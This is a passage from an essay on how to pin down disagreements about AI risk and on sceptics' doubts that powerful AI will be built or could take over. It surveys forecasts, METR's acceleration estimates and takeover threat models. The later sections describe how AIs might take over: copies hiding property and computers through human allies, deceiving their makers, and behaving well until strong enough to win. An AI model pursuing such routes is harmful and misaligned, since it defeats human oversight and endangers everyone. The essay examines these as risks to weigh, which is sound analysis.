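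Caplan, a libertarian, was responding to Paul Krugman, who had claimed that liberal economists could explain conservative views but not the other way round. Caplan offered to join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one was the fake. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. An impostor would pass if readers picked him out no more than one time in six, the rate expected from random guessing.

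The test shows whether someone can state a view as its holders would. People can pass by picking up the right phrases, or fail because they don't know the in-jokes, even if they understand the arguments. The judges may also accept a caricature if they have a distorted picture of their own side. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt asked 2,212 Americans to fill in a questionnaire about morality, either as themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants exaggerated the differences between the two groups, overstating how extreme their own side was as well as the other.

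A test about AI also has to specify which sceptic to imitate. A believer could pass as "an AI sceptic" by complaining about hype and about chatbots that make up facts, without understanding why Cara is calm. She expects powerful AI and thinks it could take over, but doubts that it would want to. In a fairer test, the believer would write as someone with Cara's doubt, and people who share that doubt would judge the result. Passing would still not show what caused her doubt or what would change it.

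### Taking away the disputed word

Sometimes the two sides understand each other's arguments but use a word differently. William James described a party of campers arguing about whether a man who walks round a tree also goes round a squirrel on its trunk, if the squirrel keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The campers agreed about how the man and the squirrel moved and disagreed only about what "go round" meant. The man goes round the squirrel if the phrase means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its side and behind it.

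In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for whether a dispute is only about the meaning of a word. The two sides stop using the word and try to state, in other terms, a remaining disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they can, at least part of the dispute was about more than the word, and if they can't, it was probably only verbal.

Suppose Hana says that superintelligence will exist by 2040, and Jonas says it never will. They agree to avoid the word, along with "AGI" and "smarter than us". Hana then says that by 2040 AI systems will outperform the best people at research, engineering, planning and persuasion, and work many times faster. Jonas finds that quite plausible. He had taken "superintelligence" to mean a machine that could foresee every countermove and discover new physics without experiments. Hana never expected such a machine,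 so their dispute over whether anyone would build a superintelligence was about what the word meant.

But there may be another dispute behind it. Suppose Hana thinks the systems she described could take control of the world, and Jonas thinks they couldn't. Then they really disagree about takeover, though they had seemed to disagree about building powerful AI. If Jonas had instead denied that any machine would ever do original research, his doubt about building it would have remained after they stopped using the word.

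The method fails when the replacement wording is ambiguous too. Hana and Jonas might both say "outperform" while she imagines a machine running a laboratory and he imagines it passing exams. They can also run out of simpler words, an exception Chalmers allows for. If they agreed about everything that would happen in a world run by AI and disagreed only about whether it would be bad, it is not obvious how either could define "bad" without a near-synonym. In that case, failing to restate the dispute would not show that it was merely verbal. A disagreement that remains after they restate it also need not be a crux, since both sides may care little about how it is resolved.

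### Stating in advance what would change your mind

*The True Rejection Challenge*, which a writer called Alicorn posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2011, asks people to commit themselves before they hear any answers. It deals with actions rather than beliefs. Participants name something they think they ought to do but don't, such as exercise. They list every reason that would be enough to stop them, and say so if they suspect the list is incomplete. They also promise that if anyone finds a way to do it that avoids all those problems, they will try it at least once.

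Suppose someone says she doesn't exercise because she hates sweating and hates being watched. A friend suggests a treadmill at home with the air conditioning on. If she tries it and likes it, those were her reasons, but if she won't try it, she has another reason she hasn't mentioned. A 2023 guide to looking for cruxes at meetups applies the same idea to beliefs, such as why a person doubts that freezing the dead will make it possible to revive them.

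The challenge reveals reasons people leave out. One weakness is that people may keep adding problems until the list is long enough to excuse them from doing anything. One participant suggested finishing the list before thinking about any solutions.

A harder problem arises when a person's stated condition is met and they still aren't convinced. In a discussion of the 2023 guide, a reader gave the example of an atheist who says he would believe in miracles if a reputable scientific journal reported that prayer had made a leg grow back. A believer then produces a report from 1880, and the atheist says he meant a modern journal. His reply is sensible, because medical reports from 1880 are much less reliable, but it also sounds like an excuse. The reader thought that it was nearly impossible to state a condition without loopholes, and that opponents would always exploit them.

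The guide's author agreed that a person shouldn't change their mind if their condition is met but they still have no good evidence. The author added that the other side may reasonably be annoyed, and that someone who has to revise their conditions every time is bad at knowing what would persuade them.

Even a carefully worded condition for changing one's mind can turn out to be a bad test. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost to IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Anyone who had said they would believe in general machine intelligence once a program beat the world champion had now seen their condition met, but would have been foolish to change their mind. Hofstadter had already told The New York Times in 1996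 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

Beating a chess champion looked like strong evidence of general intelligence when nobody could see how a machine might do it otherwise. Deep Blue then won largely by examining up to 200 million positions a second. People who name a condition for changing their minds are guessing what it would take to meet it, so they can reasonably revise how much it counts as evidence once they see how it was met.

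A person who will never change their mind can also claim an exception each time. It counts in their favour if they raised the exception before they saw the result, or if their reason for it would also have applied to a result they liked. It also helps if they name a new condition and eventually accept that one has been met, as Hofstadter did. In 2023 he said that large language models had overturned some of his core beliefs, and that he found this terrifying.

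The same questions apply to a believer who once said she would relax if AI systems came to understand what people want, and who now says that understanding what people want isn't the same as caring about it. Did she draw that distinction before the systems improved, and what would she now accept as a sign that they care?

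## Doubting that powerful AI will be built

Someone who doubts that anyone will build powerful AI may mean that it is impossible, that it won't come this century, that current methods won't produce it, or that people will prevent it. These claims sound similar but have very different consequences.

If powerful AI is impossible, it can't cause a catastrophe. If it arrives in 2130, this century is safe from it, but people will face the danger then, and the delay will help them only if someone has used the extra time well. If current methods fail and others succeed, powerful AI will arrive later and have a different design, which could make it safer or more dangerous. A ban removes the risk for as long as it lasts, so one that collapses after twenty years only delays the risk.

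### Arguments that it is impossible

Brains are physical objects that do research, programming and planning. Anyone who thinks machines could never do these things has to say what brains have that machines can't have. One common answer is understanding. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, complains that people confuse a machine's ability to manage complexity with an ability to understand. He may be right, but a program might do a chemist's job without understanding chemistry. The argument lowers the risk only if some important kind of work requires understanding, and anyone making the argument would have to identify that work.

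François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, objected to the concept of general intelligence in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote in a summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, that intelligence is situational and that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He supported his objection with the No Free Lunch theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats any other when you average over every possible problem.

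The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this use of the theorem, which he considers trivial. It shows only that nothing beats brute-force search on random problems. A reader's reply on a rationalist forum, under the title *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that our universe isn't random, and that a superintelligence would only need to outperform humans in this one. That seems decisive, since humans also do no better than worms when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

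Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues published a more formal argument in 2024. They proved that finding a program that imitates human behaviour even modestly better than chance is intractable in general, meaning the computation required grows too fast for any practical computer. Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof allows for arbitrary patterns of behaviour, while real human behaviour has structure that a learning program can exploit. Much the same objection applies to Chollet's use of No Free Lunch.

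### Chollet's case against an explosion

Most of Chollet's essay disputes a narrower idea. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that an advanced machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until machines were far beyond us. Chollet replies that our environment, not our brains, now limits what we can do with our intelligence. Most human intelligence, he argues, sits outside our heads in the rest of civilisation, so a cleverer brain on its own would gain little. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expects intelligence to keep growing, but at a linear pace, like other scientific achievements.

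Some economic research supports him. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responds to Chollet's complaint that believers treat intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural effects. He says this is a good description of how a human looks to a chimpanzee, and that the civilisation of 2017 would look like magic to someone from 1517. The chimpanzee is the better example, because people in 1517 had the same brains as we do. The change since then came from accumulated knowledge and tools, which is Chollet's point.

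Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends roughly on how much each gain in intelligence helps to produce the next. Yudkowsky calls this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop. If each generation halves the time needed for its successor, the next ones take six months, then three, and the entire infinite series takes two years. If the problems instead get harder exactly as fast as the researchers get better, every generation takes 12 months.

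There is now some evidence on this from inside a company. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

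The estimate is fragile. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR itself warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Zvi finds the result unsurprising, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

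Saying that capability is growing "twice as fast" has a further problem. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks may rank models without measuring how much better one is than another. If so, part of the apparent acceleration could come from the scale used to measure capability.

A doubled pace, even taken at face value, would be an explosion only if the faster progress kept producing still faster progress. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a response in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

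Powerful AI doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Chollet co-founded Ndea in 2025 to build AGI. Anyone who cites his essay as a reason to doubt that powerful AI will be built is drawing a conclusion that he doesn't.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also expects human-level machines eventually. But he thinks large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, won't lead to them. In a 2022 paper he proposed a different design, which would learn to predict what happens in the world at an abstract level and use those predictions to plan.

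One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each step of an answer has a probability e of going irretrievably wrong, an answer of n steps is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, that probability is 37% after 100 steps and under 1% after 500. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a system can't recover from them, but current systems can run the code they have written, see it fail and fix it.

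Another argument, from LeCun, is that text alone can't be enough to produce human-level intelligence. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in perhaps two megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large model. But people born blind miss all that visual data and still become as intelligent as anyone else, so the number of bytes can't matter that much. Developers also now train many models on images and video.

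If LeCun is right, companies will waste a lot of money before someone builds powerful AI in another way. His argument bears directly on the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because that claim covers only AI made with roughly today's techniques. But his argument doesn't show that a system of his own design would be safe. He thinks it could be, for reasons that concern its goals.

### Running out of data or money

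Language models may also run out of text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Developers have since turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeded. This has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The worry about data has therefore largely become a worry that models won't learn the judgement such tasks require.

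The argument from cost is that recent progress relied on a boost that can't last. In early 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that the length of task AI could complete was growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same doubling time from METR's November update, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then. It could still come in 2027. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign at Anthropic that algorithms, compute or data would greatly slow progress over the next 12 months, but that METR has no confidence in this conclusion.

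### What AI can do at the end of 2026

Ordinary benchmarks are poor guides to long-term progress because they saturate, meaning that AI soon gets nearly everything right. Saturation shows that the test has become too easy for AI, but not how far AI is from doing a job. In 2019 Chollet published visual puzzles meant to test whether a machine can pick up new skills. The language model GPT-4o scored 5% on them in 2024, and OpenAI's o3 scored 76% that December. Chollet and his colleagues have since released harder versions.

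METR's time horizon is meant to solve this by putting tasks on a common scale. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. It then estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. A four-hour horizon at 50% means that the system completes about half of the tasks that take people four hours. It doesn't mean that the system can do half of all jobs, or that it works for four hours.

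METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype, told MIT Technology Review that this didn't surprise him, Newsroom America reports.

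The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In December 2025 METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If mistakes came at a steady rate, as in LeCun's formula, the 80% horizon would have been about an hour and a half. So the model probably failed at some kinds of task even when they were short, though METR had few long tasks to test it on.

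The best recent argument that powerful AI will be delayed also rests on reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam looked at figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. He finds that AI could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour, and nine minutes at Google, both with an 80% success rate. Estimates that extend METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

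Part of this gap may come from how METR counts time. Naam says an expert in a particular field can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses to set its task lengths. Correcting for a tenfold difference would shrink the gap to three or four times. Naam concedes that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly. At a doubling every 3.6 months, AI would close even a 33-fold gap in about 18 months.

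His argument therefore depends mainly on how fast the horizon grows. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, AI could pass every test METR devises while still needing constant help at work. But four months is a short period, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves. Salvaggio suggested in 2025 that apparent improvements are often tricks of presentation. That can't explain the results on METR's coding tasks, where a polished answer that doesn't work still fails.

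### Forecasts and the level they refer to

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other forecasts, also gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, expect it by 2047.

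People who quote "AGI by 2050" from this survey often leave out the "if". Multiplying the medians, which is only approximate, gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It also leaves a 20% chance of no such agreement this century, so some experts share the doubt that powerful AI will arrive by 2100.

The same panel has underestimated the pace of progress on nearer-term questions. Its median expert expected the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts less so, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. These results are a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but they are weaker evidence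 about whether AI will manage the last and hardest tasks.

The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought such a coder would require an 80% horizon of one year rather than three. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any would.

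In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier again, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now infer from that report, so they concluded that the model was too cautious. Someone who gives more weight to the estimate of 1.4 should move their dates much less.

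| Forecaster | What would exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April | A coder so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human programmers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | A researcher so good that a company would choose it over the best human researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
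| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work, at limited cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

These forecasters disagree even after one allows for their different definitions, but comparing only the dates would be misleading. Some forecasts have no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count as AGI.

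A sceptic's answer can also depend on how capable an AI the question is about. Suppose Kofi gives an 80% chance that AI will do most office work by 2040, but only 3% that it will far surpass the best human teams, because he thinks research will still have to wait for slow experiments. He sounds like a believer when asked about powerful AI, but when asked about superintelligence he sounds like Ada, the invented sceptic who gave powerful AI a 2% chance. Whether his 3% should reassure him depends on how capable an AI would have to be to take over. If a large number of human-level systems could do it, he has little reason to be calm.

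### The claim that people will prevent it

The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who expects a treaty next year to slow AI development can accept all of these forecasts and still doubt that anyone will build powerful AI.

The best reason to think a ban could work is that advanced AI depends on a few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. The main difficulty is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued under a ban, reaching the same performance would take about 4,000 times less compute after eight years. A ban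 on large runs would probably slow this research, but to stay effective it would have to restrict some of the research too.

The Indian Express reports that after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A company's support for a general slowdown is weak evidence that it would stop if others did not.

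Someone who expects powerful AI to be banned because its danger will become obvious accepts most of the argument for catastrophe. Her disagreement with a worried campaigner is about politics, and she would have reason to worry if the campaign for a ban failed.

### What would change this doubt

Doubts about current methods should weaken if METR's staff start using evaluations that AI has designed, or if AI's 80% time horizon for real work at OpenAI and Google grows from minutes to hours. They should strengthen if AI passes month-long benchmark tasks in 2027 while its time horizon for real work hardly grows. If Anthropic returns to its old pace despite having better AI assistants, that would support Chollet's view that other bottlenecks take over.

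Some evidence would support a sceptic's argument while making powerful AI more likely. If a system built on LeCun's ideas overtook language models, he would have been right about the methods, but his argument would no longer reassure the people who had relied on it. Other evidence would bear on whether powerful AI will be prevented, such as the United States and China signing a treaty with inspections, or talks on one collapsing.

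A missed deadline should also count as evidence that powerful AI won't be built, but it need not be decisive. Suppose Lena gives a 50% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028, a 30% chance that it will do so later this century, and a 20% chance that it won't do so this century. If 2028 arrives without such AI, and she has learned nothing else, her 20% should rise to 40%. She should still give a 60% chance that it will arrive this century.

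## Doubting that a powerful AI could take over

Ben, the invented sceptic, expects powerful AI and thinks it would probably be hostile, but he gives it only a 1.6% chance of taking over if it tried. We can test his doubt by supposing that a great many powerful AI systems exist and want control of the world, then asking what would stop them.

### Takeover without extinction

MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to take over and kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* compares people to crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without malice.

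One commenter agreed that such an AI would probably take over, but thought humanity would more likely than not survive, because keeping people alive would take so little of the AI's resources. A billionth of the world's annual output is only about $100,000, and people already spend more than that on monkeys. The commenter gave a 40% chance that AIs would care about us at least that much, and thought a bargain might save us even if they didn't.

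A defender of the essay pointed to what people have done to the habitats of monkeys and apes. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, answered that this comparison suggests a great many deaths but not extinction, since there are still monkeys. The defender replied that an AI might care about us even less than we care about monkeys, and added that the wolves of 20,000 years ago would not have chosen to become dogs.

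As another commenter explained, Shlegeris thinks most of the harm from a takeover would come from losing nearly all the resources of the future, so he wasn't saying that survival would make a takeover acceptable. The two sides disagreed about extinction, but both dreaded a takeover, so a sceptic would not have reassured either side by convincing them that people would survive.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

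Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, examined the claim about extinction in a 2025 report. One of them, Michael Vermeer, wrote about it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to find one. They considered nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate, using published research and interviews with specialists to work out what an AI would have to do in each case.

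Nuclear war looked insufficient to cause extinction, because people are so numerous and widely spread that some would probably survive even if every warhead exploded. Heating the climate enough would take an industrial effort that would be hard to hide. Pandemics worried the researchers more, as ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises, but even a very deadly one would probably leave isolated survivors whom the AI would then have to find. The researchers concluded that causing extinction would be extremely hard but couldn't rule it out. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep itself running after people were gone.

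The hypothesis sets a high bar for worry, since a scenario can be far from conclusive and still be likely enough to matter. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* also objects that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later, with billions of years to carry out its plan, so "there's no hurry". This objection seems right about the order of events, but it assumes the AI has already won, which is what Ben doubts. RAND's conclusion doesn't support his doubt either, because an AI could take over without causing extinction.

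### Losing control gradually

A takeover could happen in a sudden attack or over decades. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does all this work, that need disappears, and people may lose their influence over the institutions they live under.

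People could lose control without any AI attacking anyone, or even wanting control. A company might let AI set its prices, then choose its suppliers, then hire its managers, because each change makes money. People might approve of every step but object to the result when they can no longer reverse it. Asking Ben whether a hostile AI would win misses this danger, because people could lose control this way even if he is right that they would win any fight.

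### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Many arguments that AI could take over rely on superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that human-level AI could be enough. By defeat he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. He leaves aside why they might do so. If someone doesn't believe that AI could defeat humanity, he expects to be "miscommunicating in pretty much any conversation about AI" with them.

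His argument has five steps:

1. AI systems can do roughly any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer, and for some reason they coordinate to overthrow humanity.
2. Running such a system costs far less than training it, so whoever trains one can run an enormous number of copies.
3. The copies earn money and do research, which leads to more computers and more copies.
4. Some of them secure property and computers that people can't shut down, with the help of human allies or by hiding what they are doing.
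5. From there, they gather enough military power to defeat everyone else.

For step two, Karnofsky uses figures based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power human-level AI might need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used to train the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times Google's workforce, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

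The number of copies depends heavily on the figures Karnofsky picked. He assumes a tenth as much compute to run each copy as Cotra's central estimate, and a training run ten times larger than her central estimate of what would be available by 2036. Using her figures for both gives about three million copies. Karnofsky notes that her central assumptions as a whole would give more copies than his, but they also have powerful AI arriving later, after a much larger training run. If developers could train it with only 10²⁷ operations, and each copy took as much compute to run as Karnofsky assumes, the total would fall to about 300,000, roughly the staff of one very large company.

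Three hundred million copies would also be hard to hide. Running them all at once would take about 30 million Nvidia H100 chips at full speed, which would use roughly as much electricity as Britain. Copies of one model would probably share its blind spots too, so a trick that fooled one copy might also work on the others.

Still, three million tireless experts would be a formidable enemy, and step three allows their numbers to grow. The last two steps are harder to accept, and Karnofsky supports them partly with an analogy. If hundreds of millions of highly skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, he says, we should worry. Unlike those people, the AIs would start out on computers that humans own and could switch off, in guarded buildings. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he thinks such a large population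 would find some way to protect itself.

### Dependence on people

An AI needs chips, electricity and cooling, and people currently provide them all. In 2023 the neuroscientist Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would recognise this and try to preserve humanity, since we would be as essential to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us. It could not do without us until the economy was fully automated, which they thought was a long way off.

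An AI could depend on people and still rule them. We depend on plants, and they don't govern us. Kings ruled the peasants who grew their food. An AI's dependence on people is a good reason to expect them to survive a takeover, but a weaker reason to expect that no takeover will happen.

An AI's dependence on people would matter most during a takeover attempt. Chips wear out, and making new ones takes factories, suppliers and skilled workers on several continents. An AI that wrecked this system while attacking people would eventually lose its hardware, so it would have to win while keeping the factories open. Workers could refuse to help, but they would have no reason to unless they knew what was happening. Cold Takes suggests that AIs could rent computers and buy property through human allies.

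Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help. They infer this largely from its definition, since a system that far exceeds people at nearly everything will far exceed them at planning and persuasion. The reply is less convincing for AI that only matches people. And however well an AI plans, it still needs builders to make a chip factory. Femi, the invented electrician who thinks people could always cut the power, has a good argument while people run the power stations, but it gets weaker as robots take over that work.

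### Warnings and chances to intervene

Sceptics often say that people would notice a dangerous AI and stop it. Swoboda and colleagues group several versions of this claim as the "checkpoints argument". According to this argument, before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it access weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to shut it down. They could choose differently at each point. Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one", so his version is a doubt about whether people would build such an AI.

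The argument is attractive because if people had an even chance of stopping the danger at each of five independent checkpoints, it would get past all five only once in 32 times. But the checkpoints are unlikely to be independent. A government too afraid of falling behind to ban superintelligence will probably also be tempted to connect it to weapons. And an AI that can deceive its makers about one thing can probably deceive them about others.

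Swoboda and colleagues have little hope that people could stop a superintelligence once it exists. It would expect people to try to shut it down and would prepare for that. By then, society might also rely on it so heavily that switching it off would cause great damage. They find choosing not to build it more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and then cooperate. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined. That warning was based on argument, and companies might take more notice of an AI that had killed people.

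Cold Takes also predicts some warning signs, but compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they think they can win. The comparison is a problem for people who doubt a takeover, but also for those who fear one, because governments with informers and loyal troops have put down many revolts.

People would also get more warning if AI stayed near human level for longer. One commenter under MIRI's essay thought that three years of such AI before superintelligence would make a takeover about a third as likely. In the commenter's view, everyone would see that AI was a very big deal, and researchers could study AIs that were too weak to take over and use them to guard stronger ones.

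A defender of the essay answered that a city raising a baby dragon faces the same problem whether the dragon grows up in a day or in a decade. People can test their methods only on a dragon that can't yet burn down the city, and must hope the same methods will work on one that can. The commenter agreed that some risk would remain, but not that the methods would probably fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Settling this would require explaining what changes when an AI becomes strong enough to win. The most worrying answer is that a hostile AI may deliberately behave well until then, so people can learn little from its good behaviour while it is weak.

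### Rivals and defenders

Most takeover stories involve a single AI, or several AIs on the same side. Another of the essay's readers objected that markets, bureaucracies and religions rule the world, not kings, and that advanced AI won't change this. On this view, AIs of many designs will work in many competing firms, and selfish firms can still serve their customers, as Adam Smith said of the butcher and the baker.

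One reply is that most AIs may be copies of a few models, and copies that share a goal have no reason to compete with each other. Another is that even if competition stops any one AI from ruling the world, people might still be left with less and less. Firms run by AI could legally take nearly everything people own through clever contracts, advertising and lobbying. MIRI notes that people stopped "trading" with horses once cars did the work better.

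Instead of relying on rivalry, people could build AIs to defend them. People would start with big advantages, since they own the computers and can inspect, copy and delete the AIs that run on them. A discussion of Leonard Dung's paper *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* points out that the first advanced AIs must be aligned well enough for people to trust them with the job, and every later AI must either be aligned too or lose to the defenders. The plan also depends on whether attack is easier than defence. An attacker may need only one unfixed weakness, though defenders can use the same AI to look for weaknesses first.

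Karnofsky says in Cold Takes that a balance of power won't help if AIs side with one another against people, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans. This follows from step one of his argument, which assumes that AIs coordinate. A sceptic who expects AIs to end up on different sides rejects this assumption but may accept the rest of the argument.

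So Ben needs a more precise question. Suppose he thinks AIs would have a 60% chance of winning if nearly all of them rebelled together, and a 1% chance if only a few did. His overall answer of 1.6% then implies that he gives a general revolt only about a 1% chance, even when some AI is already trying to take over. He is relying mainly on most AIs not joining in, rather than on human strength, so evidence that different models tend to develop the same bad goals should worry him a great deal.

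### AIs that fail at unfamiliar tasks

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal proposed picturing the problem as two targets in 2023. One contains the AIs that don't want to conquer humanity, and the other contains those that could. An AI can hit either, both or neither:

| | Does not want to take over | Wants to take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Could not succeed** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
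| **Could succeed** | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

According to titotal, developers may fail at first to give an AI safe goals, but humanity can survive this if the AI is also unable to win. The AI would attack and lose, frightening people into improving security and doing more safety research, which would make the next attempt harder. Humanity would then survive as long as its defences improved faster than hostile AIs did.

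An AI might attack and lose because it could have serious flaws that appear only when it tries to take over. All complex software has bugs and all people have blind spots. Bobby Fischer, for example, was a brilliant chess player who believed wild conspiracy theories, which didn't hurt his chess. Developers mostly fix the flaws that affect an AI's normal work, and nobody trains an AI to conquer the planet. The AI couldn't necessarily overcome these flaws by reasoning, because some steps in any plan would be impossible to calculate in advance and would need experiments, which take time and might alert people.

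One reader replied that companies will train AIs for much of what a takeover requires, because they want AIs that are good at strategy, computer security, engineering and running large organisations. Running a multinational company has far more in common with gaining power over people than playing chess has with judging conspiracy theories. This seems to be the best answer to titotal, although a company's managers can rely on courts, banks and employees that a rebel AI would have to do without.

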